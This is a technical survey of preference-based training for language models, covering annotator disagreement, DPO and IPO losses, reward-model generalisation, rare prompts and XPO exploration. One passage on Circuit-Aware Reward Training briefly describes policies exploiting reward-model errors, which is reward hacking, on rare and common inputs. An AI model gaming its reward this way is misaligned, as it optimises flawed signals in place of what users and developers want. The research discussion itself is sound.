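| Annotators want different things | Whether gold or silver makes a better gift necklace: 356 words against 53 | Several labels from different people, and a model that can represent a split |
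| The prompt leaves its purpose open | "Pretend you are a postgresql server": a self-description against a working command prompt | A clarifying question, or information about the user |
| The model has not learned the answer | How to find a generator of the integers modulo n under multiplication: a correct method against the sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds primes | Another label, from someone who can check the mathematics |

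Even a thousand labels on the database prompt would show only which reading is more common, whereas the user could say in one sentence which reading they meant. One label from a competent annotator is enough for the generator prompt. Labels from annotators who can't follow the mathematics are nearly random, so ignorance can make an easy comparison look like a close call.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

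Let $p$ be the probability that the next label favours the first response. The model is unsure of $p$ itself, and one way to express this is to train several models (an ensemble) and collect their predictions. If $\bar p$ is the average prediction, the variance of the next label splits into two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

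This holds because the first part is the mean of $p$ minus the mean of $p^2$, and the second is the mean of $p^2$ minus $\bar p^2$, so the mean of $p^2$ cancels when the two are added.

Suppose four models all predict 0.5. Each value of $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 and the predictions don't vary, so the aleatoric part is 0.25 and the epistemic part is 0. If the models instead predict 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, each value of $p(1-p)$ is 0.09 and each prediction is 0.4 from the average, so the aleatoric part is 0.09 and the epistemic part is 0.16. The average prediction is 0.5 and the total uncertainty is 0.25 in both cases, but the models disagree only in the second, and more data could settle that disagreement.

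The formula can mislead when the predictions are poor. At the start of DPO training, every policy predicts one half for every pair, so the formula would attribute all of an ensemble's uncertainty to the labels, although the policies have learned nothing yet.

The same formula can also separate a person's own inconsistency from disagreement between people. Let $p$ now be the chance that a particular person picks the first response, and take the averages over people. If everyone picks at random with equal odds, all the variance (0.25) is within people. If half of them always want the short answer and half always want the long one, all of it is between people. A reward model without information about who is judging has to treat both as aleatoric. With one label per person, the two cases look the same, so a developer has to ask the same people twice to tell them apart.

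In a small study in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, then judged them again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. If a person chooses one response with probability $p$, two independent choices differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, so a change rate of 32% implies a within-person variance, $p(1-p)$, of about 0.16. The true variance is lower if some people switched to "about the same" instead of to the other response. People repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones (73.9% against 58.6%), but with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance.

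### What one label leaves out

Most preference datasets have one label, or one majority vote, for each pair. If 55% of judges would prefer the first response, a single label has a 45% chance of favoring the second.

The number of labels needed to detect a preference grows quickly as it approaches 50%. The observed share of $n$ labels has a standard error of about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, and the usual threshold for a reliable difference is 1.96 standard errors. For a true share that differs from one half by $d$, this gives

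$$n \approx \left(\frac{0.98}{d}\right)^2.$$

If annotators prefer one response 80% of the time, it takes about 11 labels to distinguish that preference from an even split. A 55% preference takes about 380 labels, and a 52% preference takes about 2,400. Even with that many labels, the observed share falls short of the threshold for statistical significance about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the preference requires roughly twice as many labels.

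No developer would collect 2,400 labels for one pair, so a reward model pools evidence from pairs it represents similarly, such as many pairs in which one answer is longer. This works well for estimating an average. But if annotators prefer the longer answer 55% of the time on average, every pair could be a close call, or the rate could be 90% for half the pairs and 20% for the other half. If the model doesn't capture what distinguishes the two groups, it predicts 55% for every pair.

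Single labels also hide how strongly people feel. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, extend the Bradley–Terry model by giving each prompt its own noise level $q(x)$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{q(x)}\right).$$

A gap of one point with a noise level of 1 and a gap of three points with a noise level of 3 both give a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred. Better-or-worse labels alone cannot distinguish these two cases, however many are collected.

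Ratings of how much better one response is than another can help, but only with several comparisons for the same prompt. Suppose the ratings translate into known margins, and the model's score for each comparison is the reward gap minus the margin, all divided by $q$, which a single comparison cannot identify. If A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1 and A beats C by 3, adding the first two scores and subtracting the third cancels the unknown rewards and leaves $1/q$. If A beats C by 2 instead, the margins also cancel and $q$ stays unknown.

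Khorasani and colleagues trained a small network to predict the noise level from features of the prompt, because most prompts in their data had only one pair. Their best version with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct won 68% of comparisons with ordinary DPO on one set of 400 prompts, as scored by a reward model. That version also used preference strength and corrected for response length, so the result doesn't show how much the noise estimate contributed. The estimate may reflect errors in the models used to fit it as well as uncertainty among annotators.

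### Why DPO keeps pushing, and how IPO stops it

If a pair has ten labels, eight for one response and two for the other, the total DPO loss is lowest when the model predicts an 80% preference for the first response. With only one label, there is no opposing label to limit the gap between the two responses' log-ratios, so the loss keeps falling as that gap widens without limit.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as a weakness of DPO's regularisation. If all the labels on a pair agree, the Bradley–Terry model fits them best with an infinite score gap, and the best policy then gives the rejected response zero probability for any $\beta$. A true preference of 80% will often look like 100% when a pair has only a few labels (51% of the time with three).

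The problem arises because DPO and standard RLHF both optimise log-odds. Raising a response's win probability from 99% to 99.9% increases its log-odds by 2.3, as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. IPO, the loss that Tang and colleagues used to compare online and offline training, optimises the win probability itself. Because that probability can't exceed one, IPO has a fixed target for the gap.

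The table shows where each loss would settle at $\beta=0.1$ if the policy could fit every pair separately.

| Share of labels for one response | DPO's gap in log-ratios | IPO's gap in log-ratios |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 100%, including any single label | No limit | 5.0 |

IPO limits the damage from a single label but can't recover information the label lacks. If the true preference is 55%, many labels would give a gap of 0.5, but a single label gives a gap of 5 and favours the wrong response 45% of the time.

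Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on a toy problem with three responses and one label for each pair, all consistent with a single ranking. DPO put nearly all its probability on the top response at every regularisation strength they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference policy when regularisation was strong. They suggest that RLHF avoids this problem in practice because developers regularise the reward model, so it never fits the labels perfectly. When developers train a real network with DPO, conflicting labels on similar pairs and early stopping also partly limit the problem. IPO doesn't prevent all over-optimization, because it limits only the gap between the responses in each pair, not the probability of responses outside the data.

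### How often annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual labels behind two datasets that usually appear with one combined label per pair. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if annotators chose different winners and at least one of them had a strong preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who found it significantly better.

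The researchers then read a sample of diverging pairs and recorded the likely causes, often more than one for each pair.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Level of technical detail | 10% | 10% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, not careless annotation. This is plausible, but the counts alone don't establish it. If each of the four annotators chose the better response 88% of the time and made errors independently, about 40% of pairs would still have a split verdict. Reading the pairs doesn't settle the question either, because a split over a pair that differs mainly in length will look like a disagreement about length even if the annotators have no stable preference.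 The three-day retest suggests that annotators often waver.

Comparing groups of annotators gives stronger evidence of lasting differences. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every pair in MultiPref. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The two groups still gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs, including cases where only one group called a tie, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Across the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs.

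The groups also disagreed no more often when the two models that wrote the responses were closely matched. The disagreement rate ranged from 48% to 51% across three levels of quality gap between the models. A developer therefore can't avoid contested pairs just by pairing a strong model with a weak one, although a model's quality only roughly predicts the quality of a particular response.

The crowdworkers' and experts' labels ranked the six models in MultiPref in the same order, because disagreements largely cancel in an average. They don't cancel in the same way in training, where the policy learns from each pair. Jha also found that three AI judges agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. Swapping the order of the two responses reversed the judges' verdicts on 24% to 45% of pairs. Replacing people with an AI judge removes some kinds of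 label noise but adds noise from the order of the responses.

### How reward models and judges treat contested pairs

A reward model could reflect disagreement by giving the two responses in a contested pair similar scores. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the size of the score gap identifies pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen contested pair as more contested than a randomly chosen pair on which annotators agreed. Their Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, where guessing gives 0.5, whether trained on majority votes or on every individual label. Two larger public reward models scored 0.49 and 0.40.

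They then trained models that predict a distribution of scores for each response. One version outputs a mean and a variance. Drawing one score from each of the two responses' distributions simulates one annotator's comparison. A difference of less than half a point counts as a tie, and a difference of 1.5 points or more counts as a strong preference. Two bland answers and two divisive answers can now have the same average scores but different variances. This version raised the AUROC to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, without losing accuracy at predicting which response an annotator would choose. A version that predicts the whole distribution of ratings reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These models detect disagreement better than chance but still miss much of it.

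Even with a perfectly calibrated reward model, training can turn a modest majority in the labels into near-unanimity in the policy's output. Suppose 60% of people prefer the short answer and the reference policy writes short and long answers equally often. At $\beta=1$, the best policy under the reward-minus-KL objective writes the short answer 60% of the time. At $\beta=0.1$, the odds of a short answer rise from $3/2$ to $(3/2)^{10}$, so the policy writes it 98% of the time.

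#### Clarifying questions

The policy could respond to an underspecified prompt by asking what the user wants, but AI judges tend to give such responses lower scores. On one set of underspecified prompts, a judge's average score was 8.5 out of 10 for responses that covered several interpretations and 6.9 for responses that asked for clarification. Among the most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, Zhang and colleagues found six underspecified ones where a model had asked for clarification, and the model that asked lost five of the six comparisons. On-policy training with such a judge would teach the policy not to ask for clarification.

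Stored information about the user is a possible substitute, but it can mislead. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants compared responses generated with and without notes about their own lives and preferences. They preferred the response with notes 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9%; the rest were ties. When the instructions encouraged the model to use the notes as much as possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. A language model judge that saw the same notes predicted only 59.6% of people's strong preferences. A small model trained on other participants' choices predicted 72.8%, in a test with 291 pairs.

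#### RMGAP

A clarified prompt helps only if the reward model uses the clarification. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models do. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differed in stylistic features such as formality and technical detail, then wrote a separate prompt to suit each response. In one example, a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery matches a terse, formal answer, while a request for help explaining it to teenagers at a safety workshop matches a longer, casual one.

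Each response is right for one of four prompts and wrong for the other three. The best of 24 reward models chose the right response in 70.0% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The best score for picking the right response out of four was 49.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. Zhou and Li also reworded each prompt twice without changing what it asked for. The model with the best pairwise score gave the same ranking for all three wordings only 58% of the time.

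These errors suggest that reward models have not learned to adjust their standard to the request, a form of ignorance that more varied training data might reduce. Hidden differences in taste don't explain the errors, because the prompts state what the user wants. However, language models wrote the benchmark's prompts and responses and did most of the checking, with people inspecting a fifth of the tasks, so some of the "right" answers may be debatable.

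### Do close pairs help or harm training?

Developers often discard pairs whose responses have similar ratings. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided UltraFeedback into three groups by the gap between the two responses' AI-generated ratings, then trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each group. Training on pairs with larger gaps gave higher win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

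Discarding the close pairs may still waste useful text. Pang and colleagues trained with DPO on the clearer pairs first, then used supervised fine-tuning to imitate the preferred responses in the 7,387 closest pairs. This worked better than using DPO on all the pairs. A good answer can be worth imitating even if the other answer is just as good. Tajwar and colleagues observed that when two responses are similar, DPO makes both less likely, and imitation also avoids this problem.

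*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) found a similar pattern with a policy's own samples. It sampled 200 responses to each prompt and built pairs from different parts of the reward distribution. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 34.6% when the chosen response was two standard deviations above the average reward and the rejected response was one above, compared with 48.2% for a more widely separated pairing. Even the close pairs didn't make the model worse than it was before training. The rejected responses in those pairs were also better than average, so the small gap may not be the only reason for the weaker result.

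*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) argues the opposite, that pairs with small gaps are the most valuable. But it measures the gap between the policy's own implied scores, whereas Pang and colleagues use the judge's ratings. When the policy's scores are close, DPO still makes a large update.

How useful that update is depends on how much the judges agree. When the policy predicts one half, each label pushes the score gap in the winner's favor with half the maximum strength. If 95% of judges agree, the average push is 0.45 of the maximum. If only 55% agree, most pushes cancel and the average is 0.05, a tenth of each individual push. The most useful pairs are therefore those on which the policy is undecided but the judges mostly agree. Pairs that also divide the judges produce individual updates that are just as large, but these are mostly noise.

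### Does on-policy sampling remove ambiguity?

New labels on the policy's own responses can provide information that a reward model lacks about those responses, but they don't change what different people want or reveal what the writer of an unclear prompt meant. On-policy sampling may even make close calls more common, because a policy that has learned to avoid bad answers produces responses with fewer obvious differences between them.

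Suppose half of the policy's responses to a prompt score 1 and half score 0. Two random samples then differ in score 50% of the time. After training to the optimum at $\beta=0.5$, 88% of responses score 1, and two samples differ 21% of the time. At $\beta=0.1$, they differ about once in 11,000 pairs. This narrowing depends on scores having a maximum. If scores instead follow a bell curve with no upper limit, the same objective raises the average but leaves the spread unchanged, so comparisons stay as clear as before.

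Measurements of finished models suggest that a model's responses to the same prompt are often very similar. Jiang and colleagues drew 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compared their embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's responses to the same prompt was above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for random responses from the whole collection. The average similarity between different models' responses was also high, at 0.71 to 0.82, so borrowing responses from other models would add only limited variety on such prompts.

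These figures come from a single point in time, so they don't show whether similarity increased during preference training. Two answers can also be nearly identical in meaning but differ in quality because of one crucial fact. Jiang and colleagues found that scores from reward models and AI judges correlated less with human ratings when people rated the responses as similar in quality or disagreed about them. Part of this drop is a statistical effect, because correlations tend to fall when the ratings vary less.

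The evidence from training over time is indirect. Tang and colleagues attributed the falling accuracy of their small preference model during online training to unfamiliar text, but comparing responses closer in quality would produce the same decline. Gains also shrank from round to round in Kim and colleagues' chat experiment, which has several possible explanations.

Some methods deliberately keep the two responses in a pair from being too similar. In self-rewarding training, the policy judges its own responses, and both responses in a pair normally come from the current policy. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) instead takes the preferred and rejected responses from different versions of the model. One round of this reached a length-controlled win rate of 20.5%, compared with 17.0% for a round of ordinary self-rewarding. The improvement is consistent with the idea that similar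 responses were limiting training, but the win rate doesn't measure how similar they were.

Drawing many samples and pairing the best with the worst also widens the gap, although it can hide the narrowing. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) replaces a response's reward with its percentile among samples from a policy, and proves that, if no two responses tie, these percentiles have the same distribution whatever the policy or reward model. The top sample therefore always ranks far above the bottom one, even when people would barely notice the difference.

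A more direct test would be to save the policy at several points in training, draw random pairs of responses from each version, and collect several human labels for each pair, including repeat labels from the same people. If people became less consistent with their own earlier labels, that would mean the responses were becoming harder to tell apart, whereas growing disagreement between people would mean the remaining differences were matters of taste. Experiments with simulated annotators, like those of Asghari and colleagues, can't separate these two causes because a single reward model stands in for everyone.

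## Rare prompts and rare responses

Sampling from the current policy leaves two kinds of gap. Some types of prompt rarely appear in the dataset, and some good responses rarely appear among the policy's samples. New samples don't add rare prompts, because the policy generates only responses. They also add few of the rare good responses, because most are responses the policy already tends to produce.

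### How much use a dataset misses

Suppose a developer draws 60,000 prompts at random from everything users ask, which is about the number of prompts in UltraFeedback. A type of prompt that accounts for one request in 100,000 has no example in the sample with probability

$$\Big(1-\frac{1}{100{,}000}\Big)^{60{,}000}\approx e^{-0.6}\approx 55\%.$$

Missing one such type hardly matters, but 10,000 of them would make up 10% of use. The dataset would have no examples of about 5,500 of these types, which together account for about 5.5% of use, and just one example each of another 3,300.

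Generating new responses to the same prompts leaves the missing share at 5.5%, however many rounds the developer runs. Adding random prompts reduces it slowly. The share is still 3.0% with 120,000 prompts, and the expected number of missing types falls to one only at about 920,000. One example of each rare type may also be too few. Detecting an 80% preference takes about 11 labels, so unless the model can pool evidence from other types, the developer would need a random sample of 1.1 million prompts to average 11 for each rare type.

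In practice nobody knows the true frequencies, but the missing share can still be estimated. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of types that appear exactly once, divided by the sample size. In the example, that is 3,300 divided by 60,000, or 5.5%. To see why it works, let $p_i$ be the frequency of type $i$, $n$ the sample size and $N_1$ the number of types that appear once. Then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[N_1]}{n}=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}\;\approx\;\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n},$$

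and the sum on the right is the expected share of use that the sample misses. Common types add almost nothing to either sum, because they are nearly certain to appear many times.

The estimate depends on how the developer sorts prompts into types. It approaches 100% if every distinct wording counts as its own type, because nearly all types then appear only once, and it is zero if the types are ten broad topics. The estimate also applies only to the use the sample came from, and a public collection of instructions is not a random sample of what a particular product's users ask. Use also changes over time. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) includes a "new tail" of events that happen after a model's training data ends, which no count of old prompts can reveal.

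### What happens on unfamiliar prompts

A missing type of prompt does no harm if the model handles it correctly by analogy with others, but Badhe and colleagues give reasons to doubt that it always will. Facts contribute to training in proportion to their frequency, so the model learns rare ones less reliably. In one medical test in their survey, open models failed to identify about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt described the relevant symptoms. Most of this evidence concerns factual knowledge from pretraining, but a reward model usually starts as a language model, and one that has never learned about a disease is unlikely to judge advice about it well.

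The problem would be hard to see in an average accuracy figure. A reward model that was right on 75% of familiar prompts and 60% of the missing 5.5% would have an overall accuracy of 74.2%.

#### Accuracy and confidence under a shift

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested a small public reward model on English summaries like those it was trained on. They then translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

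| Posts (prompts) | Summaries (responses) | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar responses hurt the model's performance much more than unfamiliar prompts did, including when words were inserted, deleted or replaced at random. As summaries became slightly garbled, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model was most overconfident on these. On badly garbled summaries, its confidence fell too and its calibration became excellent, but its judgements were poor and the original labels may no longer have applied.

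Even completely random posts lowered accuracy less than the team expected. A judge needs the post to tell whether a summary is accurate, so a reward model that does well without it is probably judging the summary by how it reads. Such a model would look robust to new prompts while ignoring their instructions, a weakness that RMGAP also found.

The team also tried to detect unfamiliar inputs from the size of the two rewards. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and detection reached 73% for translated summaries but only 63% for translated posts. The method has inherent difficulty with prompts because it uses the absolute level of the rewards, which Bradley–Terry training leaves undetermined for each prompt.

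#### DPO's implicit rewards

A DPO policy also scores responses, and several teams have compared these scores, called its implicit reward, with those of a separate reward model. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds of reward model on one preference dataset at a time and tested them on others, using three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On held-out data from the training dataset, the two were about equally accurate, and the separate reward model was more accurate in 52% of the comparisons. On other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%, and the implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% at worst.

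Most of these tests changed prompts and responses together, so Lin and colleagues also tested each change on its own. For new prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. For new responses, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had Llama-3-8B answer them. The implicit reward did worse than the separate reward model in both cases. The difference also affected training. A DPO policy with a 10.1% win rate on AlpacaEval improved to 13.9% after two more rounds of DPO when the separate reward model labelled the new responses, but only to 11.1% when the implicit reward did.

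Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found that the result depends on the kind of shift. They trained six models on UltraFeedback. The implicit rewards did worse than explicit reward models on paraphrased and translated responses, but as well or better on two math datasets and one code dataset. A type of prompt missing from the training data is more like a new domain than a paraphrase, so Lin and colleagues' average does not show that DPO handles rare requests worse in general.

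Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness to how each kind of model computes its score. A separate reward model computes the score from an internal representation of the whole response, which is similar for two responses with the same meaning. DPO's score is a sum over the specific tokens in the response, so raising the score of one response may leave a paraphrase's score unchanged or even lower it.

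They also tested the idea that DPO does worse because it has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. The task was to recognise a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start, which is easy to check and hard to find. The DPO-style model picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, against 98.0% for the separate reward model, but could not produce any valid routes itself. At $\beta=1$, a policy can score every correct answer one point above every wrong one while raising the total probability of correct answers by a factor of at most 2.7, so correct answers that start out extremely rare stay rare. The result counts against the simplest version of Swamy and colleagues' account of DPO's disadvantage, but not against their point that a simple score can be complicated to express token by token.

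#### Distance is not rarity

None of these three studies measures rarity. LeVine and colleagues altered the text, Lin and colleagues replaced one dataset with another, and Razin and colleagues did both. The new text was not necessarily rare. News summaries are a common request even though a Reddit dataset lacks them, and a multilingual model may have been trained on plenty of French. To measure the effect of rarity, a researcher would sort prompts into types, count the training examples of each, and plot accuracy against the count. The choice of test prompts also matters because, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out, a benchmark's accuracy figure can mislead if its prompts and responses differ from those the reward model will score during training.

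*Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (Liu, 2025) proposes a mechanism for failures on rare inputs. Some research suggests that language models process rare tokens with particular groups of neurons. Liu hypothesizes that reward models have similar circuits for rare situations, that these circuits get too little training, and that policies learn to exploit their errors. Liu suggests finding neurons that are more active on rare inputs, confirming their role by altering their activity, and generating extra training data that activates them.

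Liu's position paper has no experiments, so both the circuits and the remedy remain hypotheses. Reward hacking can occur on common prompts too, so Liu goes too far in describing it as fundamentally a failure on the long tail. The annotators in Ziegler and colleagues' study seem to have rewarded copying on ordinary summaries, and a preference for length or for offers of further help can affect the most common requests.

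### Finding the missing prompts

Records of real use are the obvious source of rare prompts, but sampling them at random is slow, as the calculation above shows. It is better to sort the records by type first. In a log of 10 million requests, each of the 10,000 rare types appears about 100 times. Taking one prompt from each type covers them all with 10,000 labelled prompts, whereas random sampling needs about 920,000. Storing and sorting text costs little compared with labelling it.

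This can fail at the sorting step, because an automatic method may merge a rare type with a more common type that looks similar. Logs also underrepresent people the model serves badly, because they may stop using it. A rare request can also identify the person who made it, which may make the most useful records the hardest to work with.

Targeted writing can produce rare prompts without relying on past users. A developer can ask a nurse for questions about uncommon drug interactions, or a speaker of a neglected language for everyday requests. Annotators without such instructions tend to write the prompts that come to mind first, which are usually common ones. But somebody has to know what is missing, and the Good–Turing estimate only measures how much is missing. Adding 10,000 targeted prompts to the original 60,000 would also raise rare types from 10% of the data to 23%, so the training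 loss may need weights that restore their real share.

There is little direct evidence that such additions improve a policy. The closest result concerns people's tastes rather than types of prompt. In *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025) describe each user's taste by a list of $d$ numbers and study which comparisons to add to an unbalanced dataset. If the data contains little information about one of 20 dimensions, only about a twentieth of the information in a random comparison concerns that dimension, while a well-chosen comparison can be entirely about it. They prove that a chosen comparison can be worth up to $d$ of the existing ones. In simulations on Reddit summaries, with 500 comparisons added to a fifth of the data, adding chosen comparisons outperformed adding random ones by 57.5%. The advantage should extend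 to missing prompts to the extent that features can describe them, but the simulations did not test that.

#### Generated prompts

A language model can also write the prompts. *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (2024) optimises them along with the responses. One role creates new prompts from existing ones, prioritising those that score highest on an adaptive measure of usefulness, and another role answers the new prompts. The prompt distribution changes as the policy improves.

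*Survive or Collapse* (2026) studies a similar arrangement for programming tasks. A proposer writes a program and an input, and running the program gives the correct output. A filter decides whether the task enters the training pool, and a solver then tries to answer it. The solver's objective is to answer correctly, and the proposer's is to find tasks that are difficult for the current solver.

However, difficulty is different from rarity, so a proposer that targets difficult tasks may write contrived ones that no user would request and miss a neglected but easy type. The generator also rarely writes some kinds of prompt, so its variations on 60,000 existing prompts will mostly resemble those prompts. New prompts also need labels. Running a program gives a reliable one even for a strange task, but the label for a new medical or legal question may come from the same reward model whose accuracy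 on such questions is in doubt.

### Responses that the policy almost never writes

Even when a prompt is in the dataset, the best response to it may never appear in a comparison. Suppose its probability under the policy is one in a million. With batches of sixteen samples, as in Asghari and colleagues' experiment, about one batch in 62,500 would contain it, and an even chance of seeing it would take about 693,000 samples. Until it appears, judges cannot favour it directly. Training may still raise its probability if it shares features with responses that judges like, but this is not guaranteed.

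Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call ordinary sampling from the policy passive exploration, because nothing in it encourages new kinds of response. They construct a problem with only two possible responses, in which the reference policy gives the better one a tiny probability. With a constant probability, online DPO remains well short of the best policy for the first

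$$T=\tfrac12\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds. At $\beta=0.05$ this is only six rounds, but at $\beta=0.01$ it is about 134,000. The dependence on $\beta$ makes sense, since a strong KL penalty would make such a rare response not worth adopting anyway. Deliberate exploration therefore matters most when the developer wants the policy to move far from its starting point. The failure in this example is not due to stale data, because online DPO always samples from the latest policy.

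#### The XPO objective

Xie and colleagues' method, exploratory preference optimization or XPO, adds one term to online DPO. In each round, the current policy writes one response to a new prompt and the reference policy writes another, $\tilde y_i$. A judge picks the better one, and the pair joins all the earlier pairs. The next policy is the one that minimises

$$\alpha\sum_i\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)\;-\;\sum_i\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[g_\theta(y_{w,i})-g_\theta(y_{l,i})\big]\Big).$$

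The first sum is the exploration bonus, and the second is the DPO loss. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bonus, which rewards the policy for making the reference policy's responses less likely. Probabilities sum to one, so other responses become more likely.

In the example with three responses, the best policy, the 10% policy and the 90% policy all have the same DPO loss on comparisons of $y_1$ and $y_2$. The average log-probability they assign to the reference policy's responses is −0.71, −0.82 and −3.02 respectively, so XPO favours the 90% policy. This is the opposite of the pessimistic choice, and the result would be bad if training stopped there. But in the next round, the 90% policy will probably generate $y_3$, and a judge will compare it with $y_1$ or $y_2$.

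If the judge prefers $y_1$, the loss on that pair is 15.8 at $\beta=1$, compared with 0.69 for a policy that scores the two responses equally. With a small $\alpha$, the bonus can't outweigh that loss, and the next policy makes $y_3$ rare again. If the judge prefers $y_3$, the policy has found a better response. Without a limit, the bonus would keep pushing the probability of $y_3$ toward one, so the theory assumes a bound on the size of any policy's log-ratios.

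The example also shows why one response should come from the reference policy. When the 90% policy generates both responses, only 18% of pairs contain exactly one $y_3$, compared with 90% when the reference policy generates one of them. Xie and colleagues warn that sampling both from the current policy can cause the method to explore too little.

This is a form of "optimism in the face of uncertainty", a standard principle in reinforcement learning. An optimistic learner assumes that untested options are as good as the data allows, and tries them. XPO doesn't estimate uncertainty explicitly, but its optimism follows from the formula behind DPO. Under the best policy, a response's implied score is its reward minus $\beta\log Z(x)$, where $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the highest value of the reward-minus-KL objective that any policy can reach on this prompt. A policy that gives the reference responses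 low probability therefore implies that much better responses are available. Existing comparisons fix the score differences between responses that judges have seen, so the better responses must be ones they have not seen.

#### What the theory guarantees

For XPO, Xie and colleagues prove that the shortfall from the best policy after $T$ comparisons is at most about

$$(V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log|\Pi|}{T}},$$

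apart from logarithmic factors. $R_{\max}$ is the range of the rewards, $V_{\max}$ is the cap on the implied scores, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration. The important quantity is $C_{\text{cov}}$, which they call coverability. It measures how well the best possible data distribution would cover all the policies, whereas global coverage measures how well the reference policy does. With three responses, a uniform distribution gives a value of at most 3, even if the reference policy writes $y_3$ once in a million times. The bound has no term that grows exponentially as $\beta$ shrinks, which is what distinguishes it from online DPO.

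The factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$ can be very large. If judges prefer one response to another 99% of the time, the rewards must span at least 4.6 points, and a span of 4.6 makes the factor about 9,800. Because the shortfall shrinks only with the square root of $T$, this factor multiplies the number of comparisons needed to reach a given shortfall by about 96 million. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) gives an algorithm whose guarantee avoids this exponential growth in $R_{\max}$, which Xie and colleagues had considered intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model.

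Coverability can also be very large for text unless the policies share a lot of structure. And the theorem assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the XPO objective. The bonus makes this harder because it can create many local minima, even for simple policies.

#### How well exploration works in practice

Xie and colleagues compared XPO with the same procedure without the bonus. Both runs trained Llama-3-8B for three rounds and used a fixed preference model as the judge. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult user requests, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

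| Round | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, XPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, XPO | GSM8K, DPO | GSM8K, XPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.3 | 22.1 | 19.2 | 18.7 | 77.8 | 76.6 |
| 2 | 23.7 | 24.7 | 20.1 | 23.2 | 72.1 | 75.5 |
| 3 | 27.3 | 29.4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 72.9 | 76.0 |

XPO finished about two points ahead on both chat benchmarks. Xie and colleagues report that win rates can differ by three to four points between runs with different random seeds, so the gap could be due to chance. A simpler way to explore is to sample eight responses to each prompt and pair the best with the worst. A public model trained this way, with four times as many responses, scored 31.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and 23.1 on Arena-Hard.

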